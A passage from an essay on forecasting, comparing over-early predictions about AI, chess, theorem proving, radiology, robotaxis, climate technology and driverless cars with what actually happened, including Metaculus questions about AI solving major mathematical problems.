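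A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. When 17 people had answered, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Because Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann proof, that proof may never count. Given these conditions, the 2035 median is not a forecast of when AI will first contribute to solving such a problem.

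### Forecasts that came too early

Predictions that a failure would soon end have often been wrong too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some reason for confidence, because their program Logic Theorist had already proved dozens of theorems from a standard work on logic. But Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 29 years after their deadline, and the first good candidate for the theorem, a computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, came 28 years after it.

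More recent forecasters have made the same mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still depended on them in 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. The same people expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so a general habit of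 caution cannot explain their errors.

Low forecasts for AI have sometimes been right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 who answered gave a median probability of 1%, and no AI system had solved one by then.

Driverless cars show how a first success can lead people to expect practical use too soon. Five vehicles crossed the desert in 2005, but the course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and DARPA gave the teams a detailed list of waypoints two hours before the start. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project led by Sebastian Thrun, the leader of Stanley's team, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the race.
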